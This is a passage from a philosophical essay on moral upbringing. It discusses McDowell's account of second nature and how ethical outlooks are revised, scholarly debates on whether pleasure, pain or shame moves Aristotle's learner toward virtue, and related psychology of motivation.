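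McDowell can also say that the conclusion matters less than it seems. If we ask the friend why the man should sit down, she says that the guest is drunk, that his wife died in the spring, and that nobody in the room believed him. She does not offer her own conviction as evidence, and whether her reasons are good does not depend on who taught her to notice them. Macdonald explains in *The Two Natures* that, for McDowell, being subject to reasons requires an ability to reflect critically on them. Without that ability, what seems to be the pull of a reason would only be the power of a cause.

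But the man can say all this too. He thinks his uncles could see what a family's honour requires and so taught him to avenge insults. He can also give reasons, for example that the guest spoke in public and that his father is no longer alive to defend himself. If McDowell is right, only one of the two may have had a good upbringing, and that person may well know what to do. But once they learn about each other, each has grounds to wonder whether they are the one who was brought up well.

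Two people whose upbringings gave them conflicting ethical convictions are like travellers with different maps of the same valley. The one with the accurate map may have known the way all along, but now that she has seen the other map, she would be wise to check hers, for example by walking to the river to see whether there is a bridge. McDowell thinks people can check their ethical convictions too, but only by using other ethical convictions.

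### Repairing the ship at sea

In Neurath's image, people revising their beliefs are like sailors repairing a ship that they can never dock and rebuild from the keel. They can replace any plank, but they have to stand on other planks while they do it.

In Willaschek's volume, McDowell uses this image to answer Christoph Jedan, who objects that if people can acquire different second natures, we may have no criterion for choosing between them. McDowell replies that we have to choose from the standpoint we already have. To find out whether the man's upbringing revealed a reason to take revenge, we have to ask whether there is such a reason, and we can only answer with our own ethical understanding.

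The man could revise much of his upbringing in this way. He thinks that he must avenge insults, but he also thinks that nobody should hold a feverish man to his words. He admires courage, and he has always felt that the family wronged his grandmother, who buried three sons. As he watches the guest sway, he may think that being drunk is rather like having a fever. On the way home he may wonder whether staying in his chair while people laughed would have taken more courage. Over ten years he might replace most of what his uncles taught him without ever judging it from outside.

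Frauke Annegret Kurbacher and Stefan Heßbrüggen-Walter, also writing in the Münster volume, distinguish between applying a standard and questioning it. A man raised to avenge insults applies his family's standard when he asks whether a remark was really an insult, but questions it when he asks whether people should avenge insults at all. Kurbacher and Heßbrüggen-Walter imagine a traditional society that lets people ask whether things are as they believe but will not change its concepts, and they say McDowell would not consider it rational. McDowell does insist in *Mind and World* that a way of thinking may have unnoticed defects, such as "parochialism or reliance on bad prejudice", even in its standards for self-criticism.

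*Unbounded Naturalism*, an essay on McDowell and German idealism, accuses him of conservatism because his account of upbringing leaves people little room for critical reflection. This seems unfair, since he does ask people to reflect critically, but it raises a reasonable doubt about whether they can. According to the essay, he focuses too much on possessing and applying concepts and too little on adjusting them and acquiring new ones. If the man's family described every act of forgiveness as weakness, he may need a concept they never taught him in order to see what his friend sees.

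Kipf and Köhler also doubt McDowell's view, because they think that if a moral demand silences every other consideration, a person would have to feel like a deserter before he could question it. McDowell answers that something can seem to be a categorical demand without being one. A mathematician may feel that a proof compels him to accept its conclusion, and then find on reflection that it does not. So the man can question whether he really must hit the guest, though perhaps not until the next morning.

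A more serious limitation is that the image of the ship is a little too encouraging. Sailors can find a rotten plank because water comes in there, whatever they think of the plank. When the man notices that his views about insults and fevers conflict, he can make his outlook more coherent either by becoming more forgiving towards drunks or by becoming harsher towards the sick. McDowell agrees that coherence is an important criterion in this kind of reflection, but he doesn't think it leads to a damaging relativism.

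He could add that people also learn from particular experiences. If the man hits the guest and then sees the guest's children watching, he may be horrified, and this may change his mind more than any argument would. But one of his uncles might look at the same scene with satisfaction. How much an experience can correct someone depends partly on the training that needs correcting. Cadilha fears that when people disagree, their reflection will simply reproduce the convictions they were brought up with. She also stresses that cognitive biases can affect moral behaviour, and they could affect people's reflection too.

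People can in principle revise every part of the ethical outlook they were brought up with, but how much they will revise is much less certain. A man who can reflect on his grandmother's grief over a feud has more reason to question it than one whose relatives all remember it as a glorious time. Meeting someone who offers a view he would not have thought of may also help.

McDowell thinks a person who reflects on such disagreement may come to accept the other view, become uncertain, or remain confident. Kipf and Köhler say there should be criteria for deciding who is right, and that both sides should be able to reach the right view. McDowell accepts neither demand. He says that staying confident after reflection is "not a matter of applying a criterion", and that the correct view may be unattainable for people in a different cultural situation. He adds that a person who finds a custom abhorrent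 need not think she is obliged to prevent it.

In the same replies, McDowell says that people with different outlooks can always come to understand each other in principle. This is consistent with what he says about unattainable views, since the man might be able to understand forgiveness in principle but never manage it in his actual life. But then there may be a truth about how he should treat the guest that he will never be in a position to recognise.

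### Why call it a reason?

Suppose the man hits the guest, and no sound deliberation from his existing motivations would have led him to let the remark pass. His friend can call him vindictive and say she wishes he were different. McDowell wants her to be able to say also that he had a reason to let it pass, but Williams would ask what this adds to her other criticisms.

It adds, at least, that the man got something wrong. We may wish a dull guest were more amusing without thinking he has failed to notice any reason to tell jokes. The word also matters to people who change their minds. If the man gives up revenge at forty, he will probably say that he should have left the guest alone, and not only that he now wants different things or has become someone his friend likes better.

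This explains what people mean when they speak of such reasons, but it doesn't show that the reasons exist. A woman who gave up forgiveness and took up her family's feud might look back on her gentler years in the same way. Cadilha thinks Williams identified the real problem, which is how anyone can simply assert that there are reasons that only some people can see and that have no connection with what the others care about. But Williams's own view, that a person's reasons depend on his motivations, is not the obvious alternative. In *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, John Brunero examines several newer arguments for it, including some that appeal to how we reason with one another, and concludes that none of them gives sufficient reason to believe it.

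Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, in a 2006 passage that Cadilha quotes, point out that McDowell's view also implies that people can have reasons they lack the capacity to recognise and respond to. Such people would need a kind of conversion to acquire that capacity. This sounds harsh if we think a person is at fault whenever he fails to act on a reason, because we do not usually blame someone for failing to do what he could not have seen any point in doing.

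McDowell can reply that someone can have a reason without being to blame for ignoring it. When the girl was four, her cousin had a claim to some of the plums, but it would be silly to blame the girl for not yet appreciating it. McDowell has already given up the claim that people who miss moral reasons are irrational, so he need not blame the man for being unable to see what his friend sees. But this makes the reason less useful in an argument with the man, because his friend can tell him that he has a reason to sit down and he may have no way to find out that she is right.

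Axel Honneth raises this worry. In a 2002 passage that Cadilha also quotes, he says that on McDowell's view rational argument will not give a moral sensibility to someone with the wrong upbringing, just as it will not persuade a person closed to modern music to enjoy twelve-tone music. McDowell's own comparison with jazz suggests a partial reply. One can play a sceptical listener a simpler piece, and the friend could likewise begin with something the man already forgives, such as a rude remark by his small nephew, and then ask him what makes the guest different.

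This is a sensible way to change someone's mind and not mere manipulation, because she is drawing his attention to real similarities. But the uncles could do much the same to her. They could begin with the case of an insult to her own child, which she would find hard to forgive, and ask why she should be calmer about an insult to her father. Since both sides would be pointing to real similarities, we again need a view about revenge to say that only one of them was educating the other.

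Cadilha objects that McDowell's account makes recognising moral reasons a matter of luck, since it depends on having had a decent upbringing. Who one's parents are is certainly a matter of luck, but luck in acquiring an ability does not make each use of it lucky. A child who learned to read because she was born near a good school isn't just guessing what a page says. The comparison is less reassuring than it could be, though, because people with bad ethical upbringings can't discover their misfortune as easily as people who never learned to read.

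### What second nature leaves unexplained

Some critics think McDowell's account is incomplete because it does not say what an upbringing is supposed to reveal. Charles Larmore, whom Cadilha quotes, objects that the idea of second nature "does not tell us what reasons themselves are", although McDowell holds that reasons exist whether or not we recognise them and that people can know about them.

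McDowell offered second nature only as a reminder that responding to reasons is not spooky. In a passage Macdonald quotes, he says he needs "only the bare invocation of *Bildung*" for this purpose. Someone who accepts the reminder can still ask, as Larmore does, what reasons are.

Wright doubts that the reminder achieves even this much. He finds three features in *Mind and World* that are meant to distinguish McDowell's view from rampant platonism, and argues that a rampant platonist could accept versions of all three.

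Any platonist can agree that ethical judgements depend on contingent facts about human life. For example, we would judge insults differently if people did not mind being insulted. McDowell might mean something stronger, that different moral principles would have been correct if human nature had been different. That would separate him from the platonist, but Wright says that it needs a detailed argument. The stronger claim also seems not to work for logic, which McDowell's account is supposed to cover as well, because few people think that a contradiction could have been true if human beings had been different.

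The other two features are that an ordinary upbringing is enough to make people aware of ethical demands, and that those demands are within reach of anyone who has had such an upbringing. Wright replies that a platonist can say people detect reasons through a mysterious faculty that needs only ordinary training to start working. McDowell's best answer is his claim that neither the reasons nor the human capacity to recognise them comes first, but that claim still needs an argument.

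Wright suggests where McDowell might find an independent test. Philosophers who ask directly what numbers are and how anyone could know about them soon get stuck. Wright prefers to ask first how statements of arithmetic get their meaning and by what standards people accept or reject them. If the practice is in good order by those standards, we can count some of its statements as true, and no separate mystery about numbers remains. One might treat ethics similarly. Wright complains that McDowell sees no need for this work because McDowell thinks philosophers are not supposed to construct theories.

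Even if this approach succeeded, it would not settle the argument at the wedding. The man's family also have standards for talking about honour: they distinguish real insults from imagined ones and correct young men who take offence too easily. If applying such standards carefully is enough to make ethical claims true, there will be truths about when honour requires a blow as well as about when kindness requires forgiveness. To rule out the truths about honour, we would have to criticise the standards themselves.

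Birondo (2006), in *Moral Realism without Values*, accepts something like this division of labour. He draws on McDowell to argue that normative reasons are simply some of the morally relevant facts of a situation, such as the fact that the guest in the wedding case is drunk. But he says that this account relies crucially on a substantive ethical theory that allows us to call the relevant judgements true. The account answers Larmore more clearly than McDowell does, because the reasons are familiar facts. However, someone has to defend an ethical theory to show which facts are reasons, and the man's uncles would reject some theories.

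### Practical wisdom and the end of a way of life

Schuringa thinks that McDowell conflates practical wisdom with the outlooks of particular cultures, and argues that practical wisdom can have no rivals because it unifies the virtues. Courage requires knowing when something is important enough to justify danger, and generosity requires knowing when it is important to give. Both use the same ability to see what matters, and we speak of different virtues because different features of a situation can matter.

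Schuringa proposes that when one ethical outlook replaces another, practical wisdom stays the same but different features of life call for virtuous action. His example comes from Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope* (2006), about the Crow people of North America and their chief Plenty Coups.

Traditional Crow life centred largely on success in war against rival nations. A warrior could show his courage by "counting coups", for example by claiming enemy territory and making clear that he would die before giving it up. As white people encroached, this kind of warfare lost its place in Crow life. After that, nothing anyone did could be counting coups, so a young man could not become brave in the way his grandfather had.

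On Lear's reconstruction, Plenty Coups saw that the old life no longer made sense, but also that his people might one day live well again in a way he could not yet describe. In a dream he learned that he should become like the chickadee, a bird that stands for a special kind of listener. Courage would now mean daring to listen to difficult messages. He later recommended a life centred on education, utterly unlike the one he had grown up in. Schuringa argues that Plenty Coups could make these changes only because he still understood what matters.

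The example suggests a more charitable view of the man at the wedding. His family's code may once have made sense in hills without police, where a household that ignored an insult could expect a raid. A wise person there might have answered insults that a wise person in town would ignore. If so, the man's mistake is that he has not noticed that his circumstances have changed, and some clashes between upbringings are less deep than they seem.

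But he and his friend now live in the same town and still disagree about the same remark. If practical wisdom has no rivals, at most one of them is exercising it in judging the remark. Schuringa's distinction lets us say this clearly, but we can't use it to determine which one. Schuringa leaves aside whether McDowell's view of ethical outlooks leads to relativism.

The same question arises about Plenty Coups. Lear claims to say only what the chief may have thought. Schuringa mentions in a note that Sitting Bull, a Sioux chief in a similar predicament, chose defiance, and that this might have shown the finer courage. To decide which chief showed the finer courage, we would have to ask what each people stood to lose and what was worth saving, and our answers would depend on our own understanding of courage.

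## What moves the learner: pleasure, pain or shame? The debate since 2002

Suppose the girl was luckier than the boy in the feuding family, and her parents were right about sharing. We still do not know how she came to care about fairness, since at four she cared about plums and praise. Burnyeat thought that she learned the value of just acts by coming to enjoy them. Since 2002, other scholars have argued that she learns mainly through pain, through shame, or through what she notices when she does something herself. They disagree mainly about Aristotle, but their answers also bear on whether she learned anything. A child who shares only because she dreads being sent from the table has a motive for sharing, but her dread does not suggest that she has seen a reason to share.

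### Five objections to learning through pleasure

Curzer (2002), in *Aristotle's Painful Path to Virtue*, divides virtue into five components. A virtuous person can tell which acts are virtuous, understands why they are, wants to do them for their own sake, reliably does them, and reliably has the right feelings. It is easy to see how practice makes someone reliable in action. Curzer takes Aristotle to say that teaching provides the understanding, and to suggest that music trains the feelings. He finds it mysterious how anyone learns to identify virtuous acts or comes to want them for their own sake, and he gives five reasons why he thinks Burnyeat's account of this fails.

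One objection to Burnyeat is that Aristotle never says repetition makes virtuous acts pleasant. He says only that a temperate life will stop being painful to the young once it is customary (1179b35–36), and something can stop hurting without becoming enjoyable. But slightly earlier in the same chapter, Aristotle says habits must cultivate the student's soul for noble joy. A defender of Burnyeat can fairly ask what this cultivation would be if practice never led to enjoyment.

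Curzer also appeals to people who have one part of virtue without another. The brother who eats the plums chooses just acts for their own sake but fails to do them, so it seems he cannot have come to choose them by doing them. A continent person does just acts for years and still has the wrong feelings, which counts against the philosopher L. A. Kosman's suggestion that acting well eventually brings the right feelings. That suggestion might have filled a gap in Burnyeat's account. Neither case is decisive. The brother gave in this afternoon, but he may have shared on many other afternoons and learned to value sharing then. And if some people practise for years and still want all the plums, that shows only that practice sometimes fails.

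The fourth objection is much more serious. If the girl enjoys sharing as a just person does, she enjoys it as something she is doing because it is just. This enjoyment depends on her having already chosen sharing for its own sake, so it can't explain how she came to choose it that way.

Burnyeat could reply that, on his view, learning to enjoy just acts for what they are and learning that they have value are the same change, so neither has to produce the other. Curzer treats the learner's pleasure as positive reinforcement, like the food that makes a rat press a lever again, which is not the role Burnyeat gives it. But this reply does not explain what brings about the change in what the learner enjoys and values.

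Finally, Curzer argues that learners do not usually enjoy virtuous acts. Standing firm is unpleasant for a soldier who feels too much fear, and giving the right amount is unpleasant for someone who loves money too much. He thinks comparisons with games and sports, such as Burnyeat's with skiing, obscure this problem. Most people who learn to ski well enjoy it, because skill is all they need to have fun. But a resentful child can divide a bag of plums accurately and still hate doing it.

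### When virtue hurts

Curzer goes further and denies that virtuous acts are typically pleasant even for virtuous people. His best evidence is Aristotle's discussion of courage in III.9. Brave acts often lead to wounds and death, and Aristotle concludes that not every virtue is pleasant to exercise, "except in so far as it reaches its end" (1117b15–16). On Curzer's reading, a soldier defending his city takes some pleasure in acting bravely, and if he saves the city, his pleasure outweighs his pain. If the city falls, he may feel more pain than pleasure.

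Curzer finds similar admissions elsewhere. A temperate person feels moderate pain at going without certain pleasures (1119a14), and Aristotle's great-souled people dislike even hearing about their debts (1124b12–15). The second example is weak, because Aristotle means favours they have received, and their dislike looks more like pride than like pain at acting justly. Curzer's own examples are more convincing. It hurts to punish one's child justly or to admit a serious fault, and it is unpleasant to listen politely to a bore.

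These examples refute the claim that virtuous acts are always pleasant overall, but Burnyeat may not need that claim. He needs the brave man to take some pleasure in the act's being brave, and Curzer grants that he does. Curzer insists that a learner enjoys the act only if her pleasure exceeds her pain. That would matter if the pleasure were a reward that had to outweigh the loss of the plums. But if it is a way of appreciating something, a little may be enough even when the act is mostly painful. The girl might hate losing the plums and still be glad that her cousin no longer has to go without.

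### From punishment to regret

Curzer's own account, parts of which he calls speculative, starts with the majority of people, who, Aristotle says in X.9, obey fear. At four, the girl shares because her parents will send her from the table if she does not. Some children internalise such punishments and feel ashamed of grabbing even when nobody will punish them. Curzer thinks a child at this stage wants to do just acts for their own sake but does not yet know which acts are just. He identifies such children with the "generous-minded" young people of X.9, whom arguments can encourage.

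Next, she does something unjust, perhaps by keeping the larger plums, and someone explains why it was unjust. She is ashamed, and through this shame she learns which acts are just. But she still gives in to her appetite, so she is now incontinent. Aristotle says incontinent people are curable because they regret what they do, while self-indulgent people stand by their choices (1150b29–34). To avoid regret, she gets into the habit of sharing and becomes continent. Regret about her greedy feelings may then lead her to correct them too, and after that she is ready for Aristotle's lectures.

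Curzer revised the account in *Aristotle and the Virtues* (2012). According to a review in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* (2013), he still thinks that pain drives the first three steps, but he says that musical education trains the feelings, an idea he has to take from the *Politics*. The reviewer calls the theory one-sided and notes that Curzer ends up criticising Aristotle for omitting positive reinforcement.

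The account has some advantages. It uses Aristotle's remarks about punishment, shame and regret, which can seem marginal if we follow Burnyeat in emphasising pleasure. It also implies that a child can want to be good before she knows what being good involves, which seems true of many children.

Its weakest point is the first step, because it is not obvious why internalising a punishment should make the girl want to be fair for its own sake. She might only want to avoid the unpleasant feeling that has replaced the punishment. Curzer found the same gap in Burnyeat's account, though there the learner has to get to justice from praise rather than from fear. A Humean could accept the first step without difficulty.

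The next step is harder for a Humean, because the girl finds out that a particular act was unjust. But she learns this from someone's explanation, not from sharing. If Curzer is right, practice mainly gives her motives and reliable habits, and other people tell her what is just.

### Wanting to deserve praise

In articles from 2015 onwards and in her book *Aristotle on Shame and Learning to Be Good* (2021), Marta Jimenez argues that learners become virtuous only by doing virtuous acts well, which means doing at least some of them for the sake of the noble. Children could not do this if they were blank slates, so she suggests that they are born with desires and emotional tendencies that already point them towards the noble, although they lack practical wisdom and a firm character.

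Burnyeat's defenders can use this to answer Curzer's fourth objection. A learner can enjoy what is noble in sharing without already being virtuous, because she has had an imperfect grasp of the noble all along.

Jimenez thinks that shame provides this orientation. Her main evidence is III.8, where Aristotle discusses states that people mistake for courage. The one most like real courage is that of citizens who stand firm in battle because of legal penalties, reproaches and honours. Aristotle ranks citizens who act from shame above those who act from fear of punishment, because they are avoiding what is shameful rather than what is painful. He also says that the better citizens act from a desire for something noble (1116a27–29).

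One could object that these citizens only want a good reputation. Jimenez answers that they look to praise and blame because they do not yet know for themselves what is noble. She also cites I.5, where Aristotle suggests that people who pursue honour really want to be good. His reason is that they want to be honoured by people who are wise and who know them, not by just anyone.

I.5 suggests that when the girl, at four, looks up at her mother after handing over the plums, she may also be checking whether she has done well, not just hoping for a smile. Similarly, a pupil anxious to see her mark wants to have got the answer right, though she would also like to please the teacher.

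Jimenez also has an explanation for why Aristotle seems to value shame in X.9 but denies in IV.9 that it is a virtue. She thinks both passages are about the same emotion, which turns the young towards the noble until they have enough experience to follow reason instead.

In a 2022 review of Jimenez's book, Rachel Singpurwalla agrees that Aristotle's account is more plausible if learners have some innate orientation towards the noble, but she doubts that shame provides it. In IX.8, Aristotle says that a person who claims what is noblest for himself gratifies the most authoritative part of himself, his reason. If shame directs the learner and reason directs the virtuous adult, the two may enjoy different things, which would reopen the gap between them. Singpurwalla also complains that Jimenez never says what the noble is. If noble acts are those that are fitting or well proportioned, shame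 seems an unlikely way to detect them.

Singpurwalla suggests a different sequence, in which the learner first wants approval but also wants to be worthy of it, and so begins to think about what deserves praise. As she acts on her answers and her reason develops, she begins to appreciate what is fitting in the acts themselves, until she no longer needs anyone's approval. How well this works depends on how early children can tell that something is fitting. A four-year-old who protests that her brother got more juice than she did suggests that some of this ability comes early, though she may notice unfairness only when she gets less.

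If Jimenez or Singpurwalla is right, upbringing develops a sensitivity that children already have, which supports the view that upbringing reveals reasons. But a child can wish to deserve praise without knowing what deserves it. The boy in the feud wanted to be worthy of his uncles' respect, and they told him that burning barns would make him so. His wish gave him some motive to ask whether they were right, which he would not have had if he had wanted only their applause.

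### Hector outside the walls

Raymond, in *Shame and Virtue in Aristotle*, is less impressed by what shame aims at. He starts with Aristotle's two arguments in IV.9 that shame is not a virtue, and finds neither convincing as it stands. Aristotle classes shame as closer to a feeling than to a settled disposition, but a person's sense of shame can last for years. And in II.7 Aristotle praises people who feel shame at the right things, unlike the bashful, who feel it at everything, and the shameless, who feel it at nothing.

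Aristotle's other argument, that a decent adult does nothing to be ashamed of, seems to overlook that shame can also influence people before they act. Someone may be decent partly because the thought of how ashamed he would be stops him from acting badly.

Raymond replies on Aristotle's behalf that even this kind of shame has the wrong aim. It is a fear of disrepute, whereas a virtuous person avoids a shameful act because it is shameful. The two motives usually lead to the same act, but Raymond points out that in the two scenes from the *Iliad* Aristotle quotes in III.8, a warrior's shame pulls him away from what is wise.

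In one scene, Hector stands alone outside the walls of Troy as Achilles approaches. His parents beg him to come inside, and he knows that he would have a better chance with the other Trojans beside him. But he has lost much of his army by ignoring good advice, and he cannot bear to hear what people will say. He stays and dies, which dooms the city. In the other scene, Diomedes is retreating from Zeus's thunderbolts when Hector taunts him. Three times he thinks of turning back to fight, which would have meant certain death, but he keeps retreating.

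A defender of Jimenez can point out that Hector fears more than gossip. Raymond quotes Bernard Williams, who says Hector fears the criticism because he thinks it would be true. Raymond accepts that shame is not just a fear of anyone's bad opinion, since Aristotle says in the *Rhetoric* that we feel it before people we respect, including the wise. But he notes that Nestor comforts his companion Diomedes by saying that Diomedes has killed too many Trojans for them ever to believe Hector, rather than by saying that their opinion doesn't matter.

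Raymond and Jimenez disagree less than this suggests. Both think that a fully virtuous person does not act from shame. Raymond also says that warriors like Hector want to do what is noble but confuse it with being well thought of. Jimenez could call this an imperfect grasp of the noble, whereas Raymond stresses that it leads them to pursue the wrong end.

The difference would show if the girl, at nine, took the ripest plums in front of friends who thought it clever. She would be pleased with herself if she cared only about their opinion, but she might feel ashamed, even while they laughed, if she wanted to deserve a good opinion. Most of us can remember reacting both ways as children, so it would be surprising if shame always had the same aim.

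### Doing and watching

Jimenez thinks that learners must sometimes act from the right motive if practice is to make them virtuous. Hampson, in *The Learner's Motivation and the Structure of Habituation in Aristotle* (2020), argues that such views misunderstand habituation. She holds that practising virtuous acts can itself show the learner something and change what moves her. Hampson points to an asymmetry in Aristotle between doing something oneself and observing others do it. Her earlier article, *Imitating Virtue* (2019), describes the learner as imitating a virtuous person by taking up that person's point of view.

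This suggests what the child who only watches her sisters share is missing. From across the room, she sees some plums change hands. When her mother makes her share, she has to look at what her cousin has, decide how many plums would be enough, and choose which ones to give up. When he stops sulking and starts to eat, she sees this as something she brought about. She may have begun only because she wanted praise, but this does not limit what she can notice while sharing.

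Hampson's view explains how years of sharing for praise could give the girl more than a reliable habit of doing so. But the motive a learner starts with probably affects what she notices. If the girl watches her mother's face the whole time, she may learn little about her cousin. Her parents might do better to ask her what he would like than to keep telling her how good she is.

Doing something can also give a learner evidence against what her teachers say. The boy in the feud felt sick the first time he burned a barn, and he could hardly have learned that from his uncles' stories. He took the sickness as a weakness to overcome, as his uncles no doubt told him it was, though a different boy might have taken it as a sign that something was wrong. Teachers do not control this kind of evidence, but they can still influence how a learner interprets it.

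None of the three accounts was written about a child with plums, but they apply to her fairly easily.

| Account | What moves her at four | What moves her later | When she has a reason in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curzer | Fear of punishment | Shame, and then regret, at having been unfair | When someone explains that what she did was unjust |
| Jimenez | Appetite, and some wish to be worthy of praise | Shame, and growing pleasure in what is noble | Dimly from early on, and clearly once she has practical wisdom |
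| Hampson | Whatever gets her to share, including praise | What she has discovered by sharing | While she is sharing, once she notices what watching did not show her |

Hampson's account fits best with Burnyeat's claim that people learn by doing, and it does not require the learner to enjoy herself from the start. Jimenez's account makes it easiest to understand how a child could care about the noble at all, but only if we assume that in some sense she has always cared about it. All three readings of Aristotle depend on a few short passages, and whether they are true of children depends on facts about motivation that psychologists can investigate.

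### Rewards, pressure and values

Curren (2013), in *Motivational Dimensions of Moral Learning*, uses psychology to address what the philosopher Richard Peters called the paradox of moral education. Children first learn to act from good habits, and it is unclear how they then become responsive to reason. Curren thinks that much of the puzzle disappears if habituation includes coaching and conversation, as Nancy Sherman argued in 1989. But a problem about motives remains, because a child who learns fairness from people she loves and trusts may later be unwilling to admit that they were wrong about anything important.

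Curren presents the problem as a dilemma. If the girl's upbringing limits her ability to criticise what it taught her, she has no rational assurance that it was not defective. If it does not limit her, critical thinking may weaken her commitment to fairness, and she may start to take advantage of other people's fairness. He proposes bringing children up from the start to give reasons and take other people's reasons seriously, so that they can come to see themselves as both moral and devoted to the truth.

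He needs a motive strong enough to compete with family loyalty, and he looks for it in self-determination theory. Deci and Ryan (2000) argue in *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits* that people have innate psychological needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness, or connection with others. Only relatedness ties the girl to her parents' approval. She may also want to get good at being fair and to act on values she accepts as her own.

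*Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) traces the theory to a paper that Edward Deci published in 1971, when most psychologists explained behaviour by external rewards and punishments. In one of its experiments, 24 students worked on an absorbing puzzle in three sessions. In the second session only, Deci paid half of them a dollar for each puzzle they solved. During each session he also left them alone for eight minutes, when they could carry on or do something else. Between the first and third sessions, the time spent on the puzzle during these eight minutes fell by about 50 seconds among the students he had paid and rose by about 28 seconds among the others.

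This experiment was small, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant by the usual standard. It also used a puzzle that people already liked, while the girl did not like sharing to begin with. In another experiment in the same paper, praise tended to increase people's interest. So the results give her parents some reason not to pay her for sharing, but they are not evidence against praising her.

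The experiment that Curren himself cites is closer to her case, because it used a task that few people would do for fun. Deci, Eghrari and colleagues (1994), in *Facilitating Internalization*, asked students to watch a computer screen and press a key whenever a light appeared. The experimenters varied whether they gave a meaningful rationale for the task, acknowledged that it might be boring, and spoke in a way that conveyed choice rather than pressure. When the students were then free to stop, those who had received two or three of these supports carried on for longer than those who had received one or none. In the better-supported groups, students who carried on for longer also tended to value the task more, while in the other groups they tended to value it less.

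The psychologists explain this by distinguishing two ways of internalising a demand. In introjection, a person takes in the demand without accepting it as her own, and puts pressure on herself as others used to. In integration, she makes it part of what she values. Deci, Ryan and Williams (1996) describe two girls who spend the same weekend studying a biology textbook. One wants to become a vet and is eager to learn the material, while the other studies because she feels pressure from her parents. Vansteenkiste, Lens and Deci (2006) report that controlling classrooms weaken the first girl's kind of motivation and strengthen the second girl's.

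If these findings apply to moral learning, they are a problem for the first step in Curzer's account. A child who internalises her punishments sounds like a case of introjection. She might share reliably for years to avoid guilt, without ever wanting to be fair for its own sake. However, pressing keys in a laboratory for a few minutes is very different from growing up, and the experiment did not test whether people who begin with introjection can later develop a better kind of motivation.

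It also does not show that a well-internalised value is correct. The uncles could give the boy a meaningful rationale for revenge, sympathise with his fear and tell him the choice was his. He might then make revenge part of what he values, just as the girl does with fairness.

Curren adds that moral education should not threaten learners with rejection if they come to see limitations in their teachers or community, a condition the uncles would find harder to meet. If the boy knows that his family will disown him for leaving a barn standing, he has a strong motive to go on believing in revenge, whether or not there is any reason for it. That gives him grounds to distrust his confidence in revenge, though it does not prove that revenge is wrong. The girl has less reason to distrust her own views if her parents would still love her after she told them that they had always been unfair to the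 servants.

### Changing in order to understand

In a Duke University dissertation, *A Developmental Approach to Virtue and Virtue Ethics*, Liu (2026) claims that learners must change considerably before they can grasp what virtue is. Liu disagrees with the usual order of inquiry, in which philosophers first try to say what virtue is and leave psychologists or teachers to work out how people acquire it.

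Liu draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul, who asks whether you would agree to become a vampire. Vampires could describe their lives to you in detail, but you would not know what it is like to be one until you were one, and by then you would want different things. Liu thinks virtue is similar, although people acquire it gradually. A stingy woman cannot fully understand generosity, because she has never felt the joy of being generous. Each change in her may be small, but over ten years the changes can add up to a way of seeing she could not have imagined at the start.

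Liu also treats virtue as a practical skill. In the ordinary sense, understanding swimming means being able to swim, which people learn by practising. If understanding virtue likewise means being virtuous, learners have to practise before they can understand it. On Liu's reading of Aristotle, they improve through practice that suits the stage they have reached, so they need not act virtuously from the beginning. Jimenez thinks they sometimes must.

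One objection is that many people become good just by growing up among good people, without understanding how it happens. Liu accepts that this may be true early on, but thinks that people who notice their own faults, such as impatience with a fussy child, will need some idea of how to overcome them. Another objection is that learners need a theory of virtue to guide them. Liu replies that a learner can interpret any theory only in light of the character she already has, so she will misunderstand what it says about a much better character.

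This reply goes too far. People who cannot swim benefit from a coach's instructions, though they may not know what the water will feel like. The stingy woman can understand that generous people notice when others are in need and give without resentment, and she can try to copy them before she feels any joy in it. Liu's main claim is also less surprising if "understanding virtue" means being virtuous, since few people would deny that becoming virtuous takes practice. The claim is more interesting if it is about what good people appreciate. Read that way, it supports Aristotle's remark that people who have never tasted what is noble have no conception of it.

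But people also change when they acquire a vice. Liu imagines a driver who sees a homeless man at a junction, feels compassion and gives him five dollars, and another who sees the same man as lazy and his sign as dishonest. The second driver may think he is the virtuous one and the first is only showing off, because each judges what virtue is from his own character. Similarly, the boy in the feud could not have understood at ten why his uncles thought it a fine thing to burn a barn, and he had to change a great deal to understand it as well as he did by twenty.

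## Does habituation or reason set a person's ends?

At thirty, the girl has fairness as one of her ends. When a bag of plums arrives, she wants to divide it fairly and then works out who should get how many. Whatever first moved her to share, her reason may have helped to make fairness an end, or it may only work out how to achieve that end. Aristotle seems to choose the second view in *Nicomachean Ethics* VI.12, where he says that virtue makes the goal right and practical wisdom makes the things towards the goal right (1144a7–9). He repeats the division at the end of VI.13. *The Complete Aristotle* translates him there as saying that practical wisdom "makes us do the things that lead to the end".

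If "virtue" here means a trained condition of her feelings, then her upbringing fixed what she aims at, and reason only finds ways to get it. That sounds very like Hume's view. De Sousa (2024) explains in *Practical Reason and its role in determining the ends of action* that this threat has kept scholars arguing since the late nineteenth century about whether people can deliberate about ends. On this reading, the boy in the feud would plan how to burn a barn just as she plans how to share plums, and neither could find out by reasoning whether the end was good.

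### The Hume-like reading

The line in VI.12 supports this result only when combined with I.13, where Aristotle divides the soul into a part that has reason and a part that does not. Desires belong to the second part, although he says they can listen to reason as a child listens to a father. He also assigns the virtues of character to this part, and habituation forms them. So if these virtues make the goal right, a person comes to have the right goal through the training of the non-rational part.

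Other passages support the same reading. In III.3 Aristotle says that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. Each takes the end as given and considers how to reach it (1112b12–16). In VII.8 he says that reason does not teach the starting points of action, and that natural or habituated virtue teaches right belief about them (1151a17–19).

Aristotle is bluntest on this question in II.11 of the *Eudemian Ethics*, where he argues by elimination. Bermúdez's *Can reason establish the goals of action?* sets out the argument. Either virtue or reason must make a person's goal correct. Practical reasoning starts from a goal, as a proof starts from hypotheses, and cannot be used to justify its own starting point. Virtue must therefore be what makes the goal correct.

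The modern dispute began as a disagreement about Kant. In 1855 Adolf Trendelenburg read Aristotle as holding that practical reason grasps the first principles of morality, and he presented this view as an alternative to Kant's. Julius Walter, who sided with Kant, replied in 1874 with *Die Lehre von der praktischen Vernunft in der griechischen Philosophie* ("The Doctrine of Practical Reason in Greek Philosophy"). He denied that Aristotle's practical wisdom determines moral ends, which would mean that it is no rival to Kant's practical reason. Eduard Zeller developed this reading and traced practical wisdom to a natural sharpness in finding means to a given end.

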